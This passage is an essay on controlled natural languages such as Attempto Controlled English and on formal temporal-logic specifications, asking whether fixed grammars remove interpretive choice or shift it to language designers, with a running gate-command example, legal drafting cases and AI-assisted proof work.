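# Do Controlled Languages Remove Interpretive Discretion or Move It?

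## What controlled languages are and where a command's meaning gets decided

A controlled natural language is a constructed language based on exactly one natural language, such as English. It restricts the words, grammar or meanings of that language but keeps enough of its natural properties that speakers of the base language can intuitively understand most of it. This definition, from Kuhn's (2015) *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages*, is broad enough to cover the 100 controlled languages the survey lists for English alone. People have been building such languages since the 1930s, at first to help speakers of different languages understand one another, later to make translation easier, and most recently so that computers could act on what people write or reason from it.

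Restricting a language's vocabulary and grammar does not by itself fix what its sentences mean. In 1971 the earth-moving machinery maker Caterpillar introduced a controlled English for its service manuals, with roughly 800 to 1,000 words and rules such as "Avoid long and complicated sentences". Mechanics still had to work out the meaning of many of the words from context. Kuhn grades languages by precision on a five-step scale that runs from English up to propositional logic. On the top two steps, a computer can translate sentences into logic by a fixed procedure. On the highest step, the text alone determines everything that follows from it, while on the step below, some inferences need extra assumptions that the language does not supply. From here on, "controlled natural language" means only a subset of a natural language whose sentences a computer can translate into logic in exactly one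 way.

A very small language of this kind consists of a few patterns such as "Every A is a B", where A and B are common nouns. This pattern always becomes ∀x (A(x) → B(x)), which means that anything that is an A is also a B. Attempto Controlled English (ACE), which researchers at the University of Zurich first presented in 1996, accepts much more complex sentences, such as "Every continent that is not Antarctica contains at least 2 countries". Software turns that sentence into a formula of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not".

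A formal specification states what a system must do, using a logical or programming notation whose meaning is defined mathematically. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an elevator that must eventually arrive at a floor whenever someone presses the call button there. In linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of states, this becomes G(call → F arrive), where G means "always" and F means "eventually". A sentence in a controlled language is a formal specification that looks like prose. Fuchs and Schwitter, in *Attempto Controlled English (ACE)*, describe texts in their language as "textual views of formal specifications in logic".

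### Why anyone would command a machine this way

Fuchs and Schwitter started from a common problem in software projects. People write requirements in plain English so that everyone involved can understand them, but different readers interpret the same document differently. Formal notation would prevent this, but untrained readers cannot follow it, so engineers explain the formulas in English, which reintroduces natural language. A controlled language is meant to produce a single text that a customer can read and a computer can translate, query and execute. But across Kuhn's 100 languages, the more precise ones tend to be less natural (a correlation of −0.67) and less expressive (−0.66).

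*DeepSTL* (2021) gives some idea of how poorly plain English does the job. It compares 130 English requirements from the research literature with their formulas in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL that handles clock times and measured quantities. It classes 46 as clear, 43 as indirect and 41, just under a third, as ambiguous. The last figure may somewhat overstate the problem, since a writer who prints a formula next to a sentence has less reason to make the sentence precise.

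With robots the cost of a wrong reading is physical. A robot planner takes a temporal-logic formula as input and looks for a movement that satisfies it, and if the formula is not what the user meant, Greenman and colleagues point out, the tool will "blindly apply" it anyway. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, work through the command "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". It has at least two readings (a reading is one of the meanings a sentence can bear):

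- F[0,10] B ∨ (F[0,10] C ∧ G[0,10] ¬A)
- F[0,10] (B ∨ C) ∧ G[0,10] ¬A

The brackets give the time window in seconds, ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". In the upper formula, the robot must avoid A only on the trip to C, so it may drive through A on its way to B. In the lower formula, any route through A is a violation. Most existing translation systems output a single formula for such a command, so the choice between the two happens inside the system, and the user may never learn that there was a choice. Interpretive discretion is the freedom to choose among the readings that the words and the agreed rules leave open.

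### What a grammar can settle

The robot command is structurally ambiguous, meaning that it has several readings because it has more than one grammatical analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example "superfluous hair remover", where either the remover or the hair may be superfluous. The words mean the same thing on both readings but are grouped differently, and brackets would show which grouping the speaker meant. A grammar that assigns exactly one analysis to each sentence it accepts therefore eliminates structural ambiguity.

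Open texture is harder to address. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in 1945. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, say a word has open texture if there could be an object such that neither the established use of the word nor the facts about the object determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead. Nothing English speakers have ever said or done settles whether it is a cat with extraordinary properties or something else. Waismann held that this differs from ordinary vagueness, which more accurate rules can remedy. A community can agree that "tall" means at least 1.835 metres, but it cannot write a rule for every surprise because it does not know where the surprises will come from. "Mother" is a real example. For a long time nobody needed to say whether the word meant the woman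 who produced the egg, the one who carried the child or the one who raised it, and then technology separated these roles. Shapiro and Roberts add that such cases are easy to deal with once they turn up, because speakers can simply decide or coin new terms. That helps a language community more than it helps a machine that has to act as soon as it meets such a case.

A command is underspecified when it does not specify what should happen in some situation. If a man with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto says he will visit "one of my sisters", his meaning is clear, but his listener does not know where he is going. Requirements that begin with "if" often have this gap. *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?* (2021) points out that such a sentence does not specify what the system should do when the condition is false. It also leaves the timing open. In "if the tank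 is full, the valve closes", the valve might close at the same moment, at the next moment, or at some later point. In LTL (with X for "in the next state"), these readings are G(full → closed), G(full → X closed) and G(full → F closed). Translating the requirement into LTL forces a choice about timing, but all three formulas permit any behaviour when the tank is not full.

A grammar acts directly on only one of these kinds of indeterminacy, structural ambiguity. *Ambiguity Control in Human-Machine Multiagent Systems* (Pool 2004) gives a reason why designers concentrate on it. Sentence structure is much the same whatever the topic, so one central authority can regulate it, but the meanings of words vary from field to field and people working in a field keep adding new ones. Kuhn's precision scale leaves out the problem of connecting words to things in the world because that problem affects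 every language, including formal ones. Designers can reduce some other indeterminacy indirectly. A dictionary with one sense per word deals with pairs like the animal "bat" and the baseball "bat", and a rule that every "if" needs an "otherwise" would prevent one common omission, but neither resolves the example of the gigantic cat.

### The gate command and its eight readings

The following order will serve as the running example: "Keep the gate closed until the guard sees the inspector with the scanner."

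Let c stand for "the gate is closed" and s for the sighting. LTL treats time as a sequence of states, here starting at the moment of the command. The basic operator for such an order is the strong until, c U s, which is true if s holds in some state and c holds in every state before that one, so s must happen. The weak until, c W s, drops that requirement. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) gives the standard equivalence that c W s is the same as (c U s) ∨ G c, meaning the gate either stays closed up to a sighting or stays closed for ever.

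Three yes/no choices stand between the English sentence and a formula.

*Must the sighting ever happen?* Suppose the inspector never comes and the gate stays shut. The machine has obeyed under the weak version, c W s, but failed under the strong version, c U s. Most people giving this order would presumably want the weak version. No gate controller could guarantee c U s, because a gate motor cannot make an inspector appear. A machine with wider powers could guarantee it by fetching an inspector.

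*Who has the scanner?* This is the structural ambiguity. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Ambiguity* analyses the same one in a textbook sentence about seeing a pirate with a telescope. If "with the scanner" belongs to "sees", the guard is using the scanner to see the inspector (sighting s₁). If it belongs to "the inspector", the inspector is carrying the scanner (sighting s₂). Only s₁ occurs when an empty-handed inspector shows up on the guard's scanner, and only s₂ occurs when the inspector walks up in plain view carrying the scanner.

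Neither version of "until" requires the gate to open at the first sighting, because neither places any condition on the gate from that moment on. Both c U s and c W s can hold even if the gate stays shut for ever after the guard sees the inspector. To require opening, the specification needs an extra clause, ¬s W (s ∧ ¬c), which means that if there is a first sighting, the gate is open at that moment.

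Two times two times two makes eight readings:

| | The guard has the scanner | The inspector has the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Sighting optional, gate may stay shut | c W s₁ | c W s₂ |
| Sighting required, gate may stay shut | c U s₁ | c U s₂ |
| Sighting optional, gate must open | (c W s₁) ∧ (¬s₁ W (s₁ ∧ ¬c)) | (c W s₂) ∧ (¬s₂ W (s₂ ∧ ¬c)) |
| Sighting required, gate must open | (c U s₁) ∧ (¬s₁ W (s₁ ∧ ¬c)) | (c U s₂) ∧ (¬s₂ W (s₂ ∧ ¬c)) |

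People get both questions about "until" wrong in practice. Greenman and colleagues, who studied how students and researchers misread LTL, call the two mistakes "WeakU" and "ExclusiveU". WeakU is thinking that in x U y the y need never happen, and ExclusiveU is thinking that x must stop when y begins. These count as mistakes because LTL fixes the answers to both questions. English leaves them open, and people seem to bring their English habits to LTL.

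The count of eight illustrates how much a thirteen-word sentence leaves open, but it isn't a measurement. Someone else could reasonably ask how long the gate must stay open, or whether the order applies again to the next inspector, and reach a larger number. The count also omits open texture, such as whether a trainee or a retired inspector whose badge still works counts as an inspector. In practice, the readings sometimes agree. On an ordinary morning, an inspector arrives carrying the scanner, the guard sees this, the gate opens, and all four formulas in the right-hand column are true. The readings diverge on days when nobody comes, or when the gate stays shut after the guard has seen the inspector. Pool makes a similar observation about translation. "The book is on the desk in the office" has two analyses, but the German sentence is the same for both, so a translator never has to choose.

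The silences also differ from the scanner in how their formulas are related. Neither of the competing formulas for s₁ and s₂ implies the other, but within a column every formula implies the one at the top, which has the fewest requirements. A formal text cannot leave a requirement undecided, so anything its writer doesn't require or forbid is permitted. A human gatekeeper who heard the order would very likely open the gate for the inspector, but a machine that received only c W s₂ could keep it shut forever and still be correct.

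### Where the choice can fall

In conversation, the listener resolves most of the ambiguity. The gatekeeper looks around to see who owns a scanner and knows that gates exist to let some people through. For machines, Pool distinguishes between preventing ambiguity before anyone speaks and resolving it afterwards, and finds that most systems do both. When a controlled language or formal notation is used, there are four places where somebody or something can decide what the order means.

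The *designer* fixes the language. A designer might rule that "with" phrases always attach to the verb, as ACE does, so that the guard has the scanner in every sentence of this form. A designer also decides whether "until" stands for U or for W. Such decisions can be hard to see from outside. In the system that Fushimi and colleagues built, "avoid A" always becomes "never be in A during the whole time window". On the reading where avoidance covers the entire task, a robot that reaches B after three seconds must still keep out of A for the other seven. In English, the avoidance in "reach B while avoiding A" arguably ends on arrival, but neither of the two candidate formulas for the command allows that reading, because the template excluded it before the user typed anything.

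The *writer* phrases the command within the rules of the language. A writer who means that the inspector is carrying the scanner can write "the inspector who carries the scanner", provided they know that the shorter phrase would mean something else.

The *translator*, which may be an engineer, a parser or a language model, turns ordinary speech into the controlled or formal language. Some systems have no translator because the writer uses the language directly. *nl2spec* (2023) describes a tool in which a language model translates unrestricted English into LTL. According to the paper, its main contribution is that the tool detects ambiguities and lets the user resolve them, which earlier tools did not. As a related remedy, Fushimi and colleagues' system returns a scored list of candidate formulas, which could be shown to the user with the route the robot would take under each.

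The *executor* is the machine that carries out the result. It picks one behaviour among those the formula permits, such as opening the gate at once, in an hour or never. Strictly speaking, this is not a choice among readings, but where the formula leaves the behaviour open, the effect on the inspector waiting outside is the same. The executor also has to apply the words, using a camera, database or classifier to determine whether the figure at the gate counts as an inspector.

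### Why the location matters, and what is in dispute

The question matters especially for one proposal in AI safety. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks for a user (a "genie") and whose builders have prevented it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. The hope is that, with only crude models of people, it would be less able to manipulate its programmers and would not simulate people in enough detail to make the simulations sentient, but could still be extremely good with materials and technology. But working out what "with the scanner" refers to means guessing what the speaker had in mind, and that guess is a small model of a mind. The entry acknowledges that the restriction would block obvious ways of working out what people want, even for single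 commands, and suggests a possible exception for a limited model of some of the programmers' intentions. A command language that required no guess about the speaker would weaken the case for that exception.

Whether any language can do that depends on what happens to the eight readings. On one view they disappear. Fuchs writes in *Attempto Controlled English* that ACE looks natural but "is in fact a formal language", with the semantics of the underlying logic, so a machine that receives one of its sentences has nothing left to interpret. The rival view accepts this about the machine but holds that somebody still had to get from what the person wanted to one formula out of eight. Fuchs and Schwitter themselves say that the step from informal requirements to a formal specification cannot be formalised or formally validated. The intent gap is the distance between what a person means and what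 the formal text says. Validation means checking that the text says what its author wants, not that the machine does what the text says. If the choice did not vanish, it went to the designer who wrote the attachment rule, to the writer who had to know the rule, or to the model that translated for a writer who did not. Some of it may also have vanished while the rest moved, so the dispute is over how much discretion a controlled language removes, how much it moves, and who ends up holding it.

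## The case that a fixed grammar leaves nothing to interpret

The view that a fixed grammar leaves no choice of meaning rests on how the Attempto software turns an ACE sentence into logic. Each step of the translation has only one possible output.

### From a sentence to a formula

In ACE, function words such as "every", "if", "not" and "who" are built into the language, and users cannot change them. Content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) come from a lexicon, to which users can add the terms of their own field. *Attempto Controlled English for Knowledge Representation* (Fuchs, Kaljurand and Kuhn, 2008) puts the lexicon at close to 100,000 entries. Construction rules then determine which strings of words count as sentences. In the late-1990s version that Fuchs describes, every verb had to be in the present tense and the active voice, and there was no "may", "must", "probably"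 or "believe". The gate command would have failed under these rules, because that version accepted statements and questions but not orders. It also could not yet join sentences with time words such as "before" or "while".

A sentence that the grammar accepts has exactly one parse, meaning one analysis of which words belong together. The designers left some ambiguous constructions out of the language. For the others, just over a dozen interpretation rules select an analysis based only on the sentence's form. Fuchs and Schwitter write that this "resembles parsing a programming language". The software also prints a paraphrase showing the analysis it used, and a user who meant something else has to rephrase the sentence.

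The parse then becomes a discourse representation structure (DRS), which consists of a list of the things a text mentions and a list of conditions on them. Fuchs gives the example "A passenger enters a train. The train leaves a station." Its DRS is:

- Things: x, y, z, e, f
- Conditions: passenger(x), train(y), event(e, enter(x, y)), station(z), event(f, leave(y, z))

Here e is the event of entering and f is the event of leaving. Translating each sentence separately into ordinary predicate logic would give two unconnected formulas, so the train that leaves need not be the one the passenger entered. The DRS avoids this because the software finds the closest earlier noun phrase that matches "the train" and reuses its variable, y.

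Finally, the DRS becomes a formula of first-order logic. For a plain statement this only means putting "there is" (∃) in front of each listed thing and "and" between the conditions:

- ∃x ∃y ∃z ∃e ∃f (passenger(x) ∧ train(y) ∧ event(e, enter(x, y)) ∧ station(z) ∧ event(f, leave(y, z)))

Conditional sentences have a DRS with an if-part and a then-part. "If a passenger alerts a driver then the driver stops a train" becomes:

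- ∀x ∀y ∀e ((passenger(x) ∧ driver(y) ∧ event(e, alert(x, y))) → ∃z ∃f (train(z) ∧ event(f, stop(y, z))))

Here, "a passenger" means any passenger, while "a train" means some train. English speakers understand the difference without noticing it. In ACE, the meaning of "a" depends only on whether the phrase is in the if-part or the then-part.

This process uses no information about who wrote the sentence, where, or why. The only context is the earlier text, which the software also handles by a fixed rule. A theorem prover can then work directly with the formula. Given "A passenger enters a train" and the question "Who enters a train?", it deduces the answer "A passenger".

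### Why the designers kept context out

ACE's designers could have let the software use context, and Fuchs considers two established ways to do this. One is to generate every reading and discard the implausible ones, either by asking the user or by consulting stored background knowledge. The other is to produce a single incomplete representation and fill in the gaps from context. Both are hard to build because the background knowledge people use is very difficult to write down. Fuchs's main objection is that the same construction could then mean different things in different contexts. That may be desirable for ordinary language, but he thinks it would make specifications extremely difficult to write and even harder to read. Presumably reading suffers more because the reader has to reconstruct a context the writer already had. ACE therefore resolves ambiguity "without any recourse to the context".

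The designers also claim that this requires little effort from users. Fuchs, Kaljurand and Kuhn tell learners that anyone who knows English already knows most of ACE, and that the language avoids dividing people into those who understand formal notation and those who don't. Fuchs cites reports from Boeing and Caterpillar that people can learn the companies' controlled languages in a few days and become competent in a few weeks.

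That evidence is weaker than it looks. The companies use their languages for technical documentation, which people read, and Caterpillar's original version left mechanics to work out many words from context. A technician who learns to write short, plain sentences in a few days has not necessarily learned to predict which formula a sentence will become. Fuchs himself warns that people have to learn ACE as they would any other formal language.

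### Dijkstra's argument for narrow interfaces

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra also wanted machines to receive formal texts, but he saw no advantage in making those texts look like prose. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979), he attacked the proposal that people should instruct computers in their native languages. Its supporters reasoned that if the machine did more of the work, the person would do less.

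This would follow if there were a fixed amount of work to share out. Dijkstra replies that an interface creates work of its own, because each side has to communicate across it, and that changing the interface can increase the work on both sides. He says this is why engineers had come to prefer "narrow interfaces", which, roughly, allow only a small set of well-defined messages. This implies that a narrower interface can reduce the work on both sides. In the gate example, if the order arrives as a formula instead of in plain English, the controller doesn't have to pick one of eight formulas, and the person who gave the order doesn't have to find out which one it picked.

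Dijkstra also thought that formal notation directly helps the person using it. Manipulating a formal text correctly only requires following a few simple rules, which exclude a great deal of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their own language. He argues from history that Greek mathematics got stuck because it stayed verbal and pictorial, that algebra in the Islamic world died when it went back to prose, and that progress resumed with the symbols of Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole. This account is only a few lines long and considers no other causes, so it is weak evidence. But the point about rules doesn't depend on it, because schoolchildren now routinely manipulate symbols to solve problems that once took exceptional talent.

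Dijkstra ended with a hunch that machines programmable in ordinary language would be as difficult to use as to make. A recent case seems to count against this. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at the AI company Anthropic, used a couple of short prompts to get an AI model to produce 16 sets of changes fixing bugs in a piece of software. The model found the bugs by translating the code into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and sometimes into the specification language TLA+. Dijkstra had imagined a world in which people could only ever address computers in their native tongue. He guessed that computer science there would consist mainly of working out how to get from that to a well-defined formal system, and that this might take a few thousand years. He was far too pessimistic about the time, but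 Cherny's model did rely on a formal system to act on his prompts.

Dijkstra's argument only partly supports the designers of ACE. For him, the "naturalness" of ordinary language comes down to how easily it lets us make "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". An ACE sentence has the precision he wanted, but it also has the appearance he distrusted. Because a wrong ACE sentence can look like good English, a reader may miss an error that someone who reads logic would have a fair chance of seeing in a formula. He also did not think that formal notation guarantees sensible results. Programming still requires care because a machine will carry out nonsensical instructions exactly as written.

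### Properties that nearly everyone understands the same way

A formal statement leaves the least to argue about when people already agree on what they want. If a hundred programmers ask for a program that never crashes with a memory error, nearly all of them will mean the same thing.

The largest demonstration so far concerns this kind of property. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents work with the start-up Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any makes it fail. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report on the Russian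 technology news site OpenNET, says that the researchers converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications automatically. Nobody therefore had to decide afresh what "correct" should mean for these programs.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the guarantee for 239 fuzz-test programs. For any input under 64 megabytes, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check programmers put in the code). The proof covers all of those inputs, while a fuzz test can try only some of them.

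By OpenNET's account, the proofs run to about 600,000 lines for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions. Nobody needs to read them. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a proof checker is a small program that rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter whether the model that wrote the proof sometimes makes things up. The checker here was the core of a system called Rocq. To know what the result means, a person has to read the specification and the assumptions behind it. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat, and Claude wrote fixes.

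The limits of the result are just as definite:

- It applies to the chosen entry points, not to every way of using a library.
- It concerns a mathematical model of a single-threaded program running on a RISC-V processor under Linux with a fixed memory budget. It does not cover real hardware that departs from the model.
- It does not show that the libraries give right answers. A library that returned the wrong result every time, without crashing or failing an assertion, would meet the specification.
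- Some targets remained unproved, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those.

Such properties suit the removal view so well both because their meaning is shared and because the words refer to things inside a computer. Unlike "inspector", the words "memory", "instruction" and "exit" are defined in the mathematical model, so the checker can determine whether they apply without information about the outside world.

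An earlier case suggests how well this kind of guarantee holds up under attack. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes lean-zip, an implementation of the compression format zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved in Lean without human help. A tester then used Claude to look for faults. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the outcome. In 105 million executions, the program's own code produced no memory errors. The tester found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. Either side of the dispute could cite this result. The guarantee held completely for what the proofs covered, but somebody had to decide what that would be, and a user who hears that a program is "proved correct" may well assume the proofs cover something different.

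Law shows a similar pattern. *The Variable Determinacy Thesis* (Surden, 2011) asks what an area of law must be like for computers to settle its outcomes. Surden's answer depends on the choices officials have when making a decision, such as which rules apply and how to apply them. The more choices they have, the harder the result is to predict. On this account, determinacy is the absence of choice, and it ranges from high in income tax to low in free-speech law. Programs such as TurboTax contain a version of the tax code that a computer can apply, and the US tax authority routinely accepts their conclusions. Constitutional cases in general are so hard to predict that in one study Surden cites, experts were right about Supreme Court decisions only 59 percent of the time.

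This gives the removal view limited support, because language is only part of Surden's explanation of why tax law is computable. Explicit rules and restrictive words reduce officials' choices, and so do norms of forbearance. Officials could regularly question whether the published statutes and regulations really settle what a taxpayer owes, but they mostly don't, and people can rely on the rules as a result. Translating free-speech law into a formal language would not by itself produce that restraint. TurboTax also needs the user to supply the "facts", a word Surden puts in quotation marks. Whether a dinner was a business expense is partly a legal question, and the taxpayer has usually answered it by the time the program starts calculating. Surden thinks comparatively few areas of law are this determinate. If he is right, computers do best in the parts of law where officials had little discretion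 to begin with.

### One meaning and the intended meaning

A sentence can have exactly one meaning without having the meaning its author intended. Fuchs and colleagues write that each ACE text has one interpretation, but that the same text read as English can mean other things. One of their examples is "A man sees a girl with a green dress." English speakers assume the girl is wearing the dress, but under ACE's rule for "with", the man is using the dress to see her. Fuchs and colleagues list it as an open problem that the rules do not always produce the natural interpretation.

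Nobody is likely to miss that mistake in a paraphrase. A subtler one occurs in a text the designers use to show off the language, their rewriting of a safety notice from London Underground trains. The original began "Press the alarm signal button to alert the driver." The ACE version in Fuchs's appendix is "If a passenger presses the alarm signal button then the passenger alerts the driver." Written out as a formula, the DRS printed beneath it is:

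- ∀x ∀y ∀e ((passenger(x) ∧ alarm_signal_button(y) ∧ event(e, press(x, y))) → ∃z ∃f (driver(z) ∧ event(f, alert(x, z))))

This requires only that some driver receives the alert. Nothing in it or in the other four sentences of the notice connects that driver to the passenger's train. An alarm that rang in the cab of a train on a different line would satisfy the specification. The English sentence looks fine because any reader automatically assumes it means the driver of the passenger's train.

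Computer-checked mathematics shows how often a precise formal statement differs from the intended one, even in a field where people agree on the meaning of terms about as closely as in any other. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, many with proofs that a computer had checked. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 checked files, or 13 percent, did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. Each of those files had a single precise meaning and a proof that the software had confirmed was valid, but the proof was of a different statement from the one the paper claimed.

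Practitioners of formal verification have drawn the same distinction as AI has made proofs easy to produce. Tolmach and Klaus argue that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They work for a verification company and so have a commercial interest in this claim, but the 38 files support it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technology but still finds that people mean many different things by calling a system "formally verified".

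### What the claim secures if it covers only the executor

Defenders of the removal view can reply that no machine misinterpreted anything in these examples. The error in the alarm notice was there before any machine received the text. They claim that the executor has nothing to interpret, and that claim still holds.

The reply is correct, but a fixed grammar gives the executor one logical form for each sentence, and people still have to attach the words to things. Under Fuchs's definition, which is standard in logic, an ACE text is true in a model exactly when its DRS is true in that model. The model specifies which things are drivers, which are trains, and so on, and the grammar doesn't supply it. The parser treats content words as bare symbols, so "unacceptable" has no connection with "acceptable" until a user adds a sentence such as "Everything that is not acceptable is unacceptable."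 For the 123 libraries, the researchers supplied a mathematical model of the processor along with the specification, which is why so little was left to interpret.

Within those limits, the executor is still much better off than a machine that takes orders in plain English, most obviously because the same text produces the same formula for every user on every occasion. Fuchs and colleagues count this "reliable, reproducible" behaviour among the main advantages of their approach. It does depend on using the same version of the language. If a text mentions "the train" without having introduced one, the phrase refers to one unique train in the early ACE of Fuchs and Schwitter, but means "a train" in the 2008 version. An order written under the earlier rule and processed under the later one would change its meaning without warning, so anyone who stores commands for later use has to store the version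 of the grammar with them.

People can also inspect the meaning in advance, because the formula exists before the machine does anything. Besides the paraphrase, ACE's designers planned several ways to do this. A user can ask what would follow if another event occurred, or what conditions would lead to a given event. In one of Fuchs's examples, a user who asks when a driver stops a train gets two conditions, that a passenger alerts a driver or that a train arrives at a station. The user can also execute the specification and read a step-by-step trace of simulated events. Someone who asked whom the passenger alerts would get the answer "a driver" and might notice that this isn't good enough, but they would have to think of asking. Fuchs concedes that validation can be difficult, since users may struggle to relate a specification's consequences to requirements they never fully spelled out.

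Lastly, the executor does not have to guess at run time what the speaker meant. A gate controller that holds the formula c W s₂ does not have to work out whether "with the scanner" was about the guard or the inspector. If anyone guessed, they did so earlier, when there was still time to correct the guess. The controller still has to apply the words and pick a permitted behaviour, but neither task requires inferring what the speaker had in mind. This also has a drawback. If a fire broke out behind the gate before any inspector arrived, a human gatekeeper would realise at once that the order was never meant for this situation and would open the gate, but under c W s₂ it has to stay closed.

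## The case that the choice moves to the language designer

The ACE parser returns one formula per sentence by applying interpretation rules that a few researchers in Zurich wrote. On the designer view, these rules are interpretive choices like any others, because the designers could have picked different ones.

### The rules and the readings they exclude

Schwertel's *Controlling Plural Ambiguities in Attempto Controlled English (ACE)* sets out the main rules and proposes an extension to plurals. The table applies four of the rules, mostly to Schwertel's examples.

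| Sentence | Readings in English | Reading under ACE's rule | Wording for the other reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| John enters a card with a code. | The card has a code, or John uses a code to enter the card | John uses a code | John enters a card that has a code. |
| The guard greets the inspector. He opens the gate. | The guard opens it, or the inspector does | The inspector opens it | The guard greets the inspector. The guard opens the gate. |
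| A device controls every pump. | One device controls all the pumps, or each pump has a device, perhaps its own | One device controls them all | For every pump a device controls the pump. |
| Three girls lift a table. | They lift one table together, or each girl lifts a table | They lift it together | Three girls each lift a table. |

The attachment rule makes an optional prepositional phrase modify the verb. For the card sentence, the software prints the paraphrase "John {enters a card with a code}", and Schwertel concedes that the user probably didn't mean this. The rewording works because a separate rule attaches "who", "which" and "that" clauses to the noun phrase just before them.

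In ACE, a pronoun refers to the most recent noun phrase that agrees with it in number and gender and is "accessible" (roughly, not confined to the scope of an earlier "every" or "no"). The designers banned one kind of plural pronoun instead of writing a rule to interpret it. ACE rejects "John likes Mary. They are in London" because "they" would have to combine two separate phrases. The writer then has to spell out who is meant. Where there is a rule, the designers have already made that choice, and the writer can only tell from the paraphrase that there was a choice to make.

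For quantifiers such as "a" and "every", the one that comes first in the sentence has the wider scope. The two readings of the pump sentence are:

- ∃d (device(d) ∧ ∀p (pump(p) → controls(d, p)))
- ∀p (pump(p) → ∃d (device(d) ∧ controls(d, p)))

ACE always produces the upper formula. An engineer who only wanted every pump to have some controller, but happened to mention the device first, has ruled out a plant where two controllers each run half the pumps. In ordinary English the engineer could reverse the order by writing "Every pump is controlled by a device", but ACE has no passive.

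Plurals gave the designers the most trouble. Linguists have found up to eight readings of "Four men lift three tables." The men can act as a group or individually, and the tables can be lifted as a group or individually, which makes four combinations. Either phrase can have scope over the other, which doubles the number to eight, but scope makes no difference when both are groups, so only seven are distinct. The eighth is a "cumulative" reading, in which four men lift three tables in total, however the lifting is divided among them. For example, two men might lift two tables while the other two lift the third.

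Schwertel reduces eight readings to two in three steps. The scope rule excludes readings on which the tables take scope over the men, including one with three tables and twelve men, which leaves five. Schwertel then treats the grouping of the tables as unspecified rather than ambiguous, which leaves three. Finally, Schwertel treats the cumulative reading as a special case of the group reading, which leaves two. Users then have to learn only that the men act individually with "each" and as a group, in a broad sense, without it.

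The scope rule discards readings, but the other two steps merge them into a formula that is true under many arrangements. This does little harm in a description, but in a command it leaves the choice to the executor. A robot ordered to lift three tables may lift them one at a time or in a stack, and a user who doesn't want them stacked has to add "one-by-one". Designers therefore decide both which reading applies and how much to leave to the machine.

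Schwertel wanted the rules to be intuitive and systematic enough for a computer to apply, and found these aims "sometimes hard to reconcile". Some defaults have little to do with how people use English. The group reading needs no extra word because Schwertel did not want to burden users with one. A plural without an article always means "some", so "Inspectors carry scanners" means only that some inspectors do, although most English speakers would take it to be about inspectors in general. Schwertel strongly discourages such sentences for this reason.

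In the gate command, the attachment rule means that the guard has the scanner, which eliminates four of the eight readings. If the designer also decides that "until" is weak and implies no duty to open the gate, only c W s₁ remains. The designer can settle all three questions without knowing about the gate.

### Opposite rules for Swiss statutes

Another group at the University of Zurich made some of these choices differently. In *Controlled Natural Language for Knowledge-Based Legal Information Systems*, Hoefler and Bünzli describe Controlled Legal German, a restricted form of Swiss legal German that they developed with legal editors at the Swiss Federal Chancellery. In their language, a phrase attaches to the closest possible candidate. One statute lets the Federal Supreme Court supply its own "goods and services in the sector of logistics", and under this rule "in the sector of logistics"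 limits the services but not the goods. In the gate command, the same rule would make the inspector the one with the scanner, so with a weak "until" the result would be c W s₂. The same order would therefore require a different person to hold the scanner depending on which language's rule applied.

The languages also differ on plurals. Swiss law requires "the party representatives" in a case to identify themselves with a letter of attorney. In Controlled Legal German, this means that each representative must provide a letter, whereas under ACE's default reading, one letter for the whole group would be enough. Both languages use the same scope rule, however, which Hoefler and Bünzli say usually gives the more intuitive reading.

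Such choices need not be arbitrary. *Controlling Ambiguities in Legislative Language* (Bünzli and Höfler, 2012), a later paper by the same researchers, says that its rules follow existing drafting conventions and the frequency of each usage wherever possible. A rule based on frequency will usually be right, but it will give the wrong reading whenever a drafter meant the rarer one.

The adverb *grundsätzlich* is the clearest case of a convention that a designer adopted. In everyday German it can mean "strictly, without exception" or "in principle, with exceptions", which are nearly opposites. Swiss legal German always uses it in the second sense, and Controlled Legal German makes that its only meaning. The Federal Supreme Court Act requires that decisions *grundsätzlich* appear in anonymised form. Under the rule, this permits exceptions, though a layperson could read it as a guarantee. Fixing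 the word's meaning does not define those exceptions, so a court still has something to decide.

Hoefler and Bünzli also let drafters opt out of some rules. The legislators who wrote "The Federal Assembly elects the judges" deliberately left open whether the judges are elected individually or as a body, and a drafter can choose a setting that keeps this open. For some attachments, the software can prompt the drafter to say what they meant and store the answer with the formula. A designer can return part of the choice to the drafter in these ways.

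### What counts as an inspector

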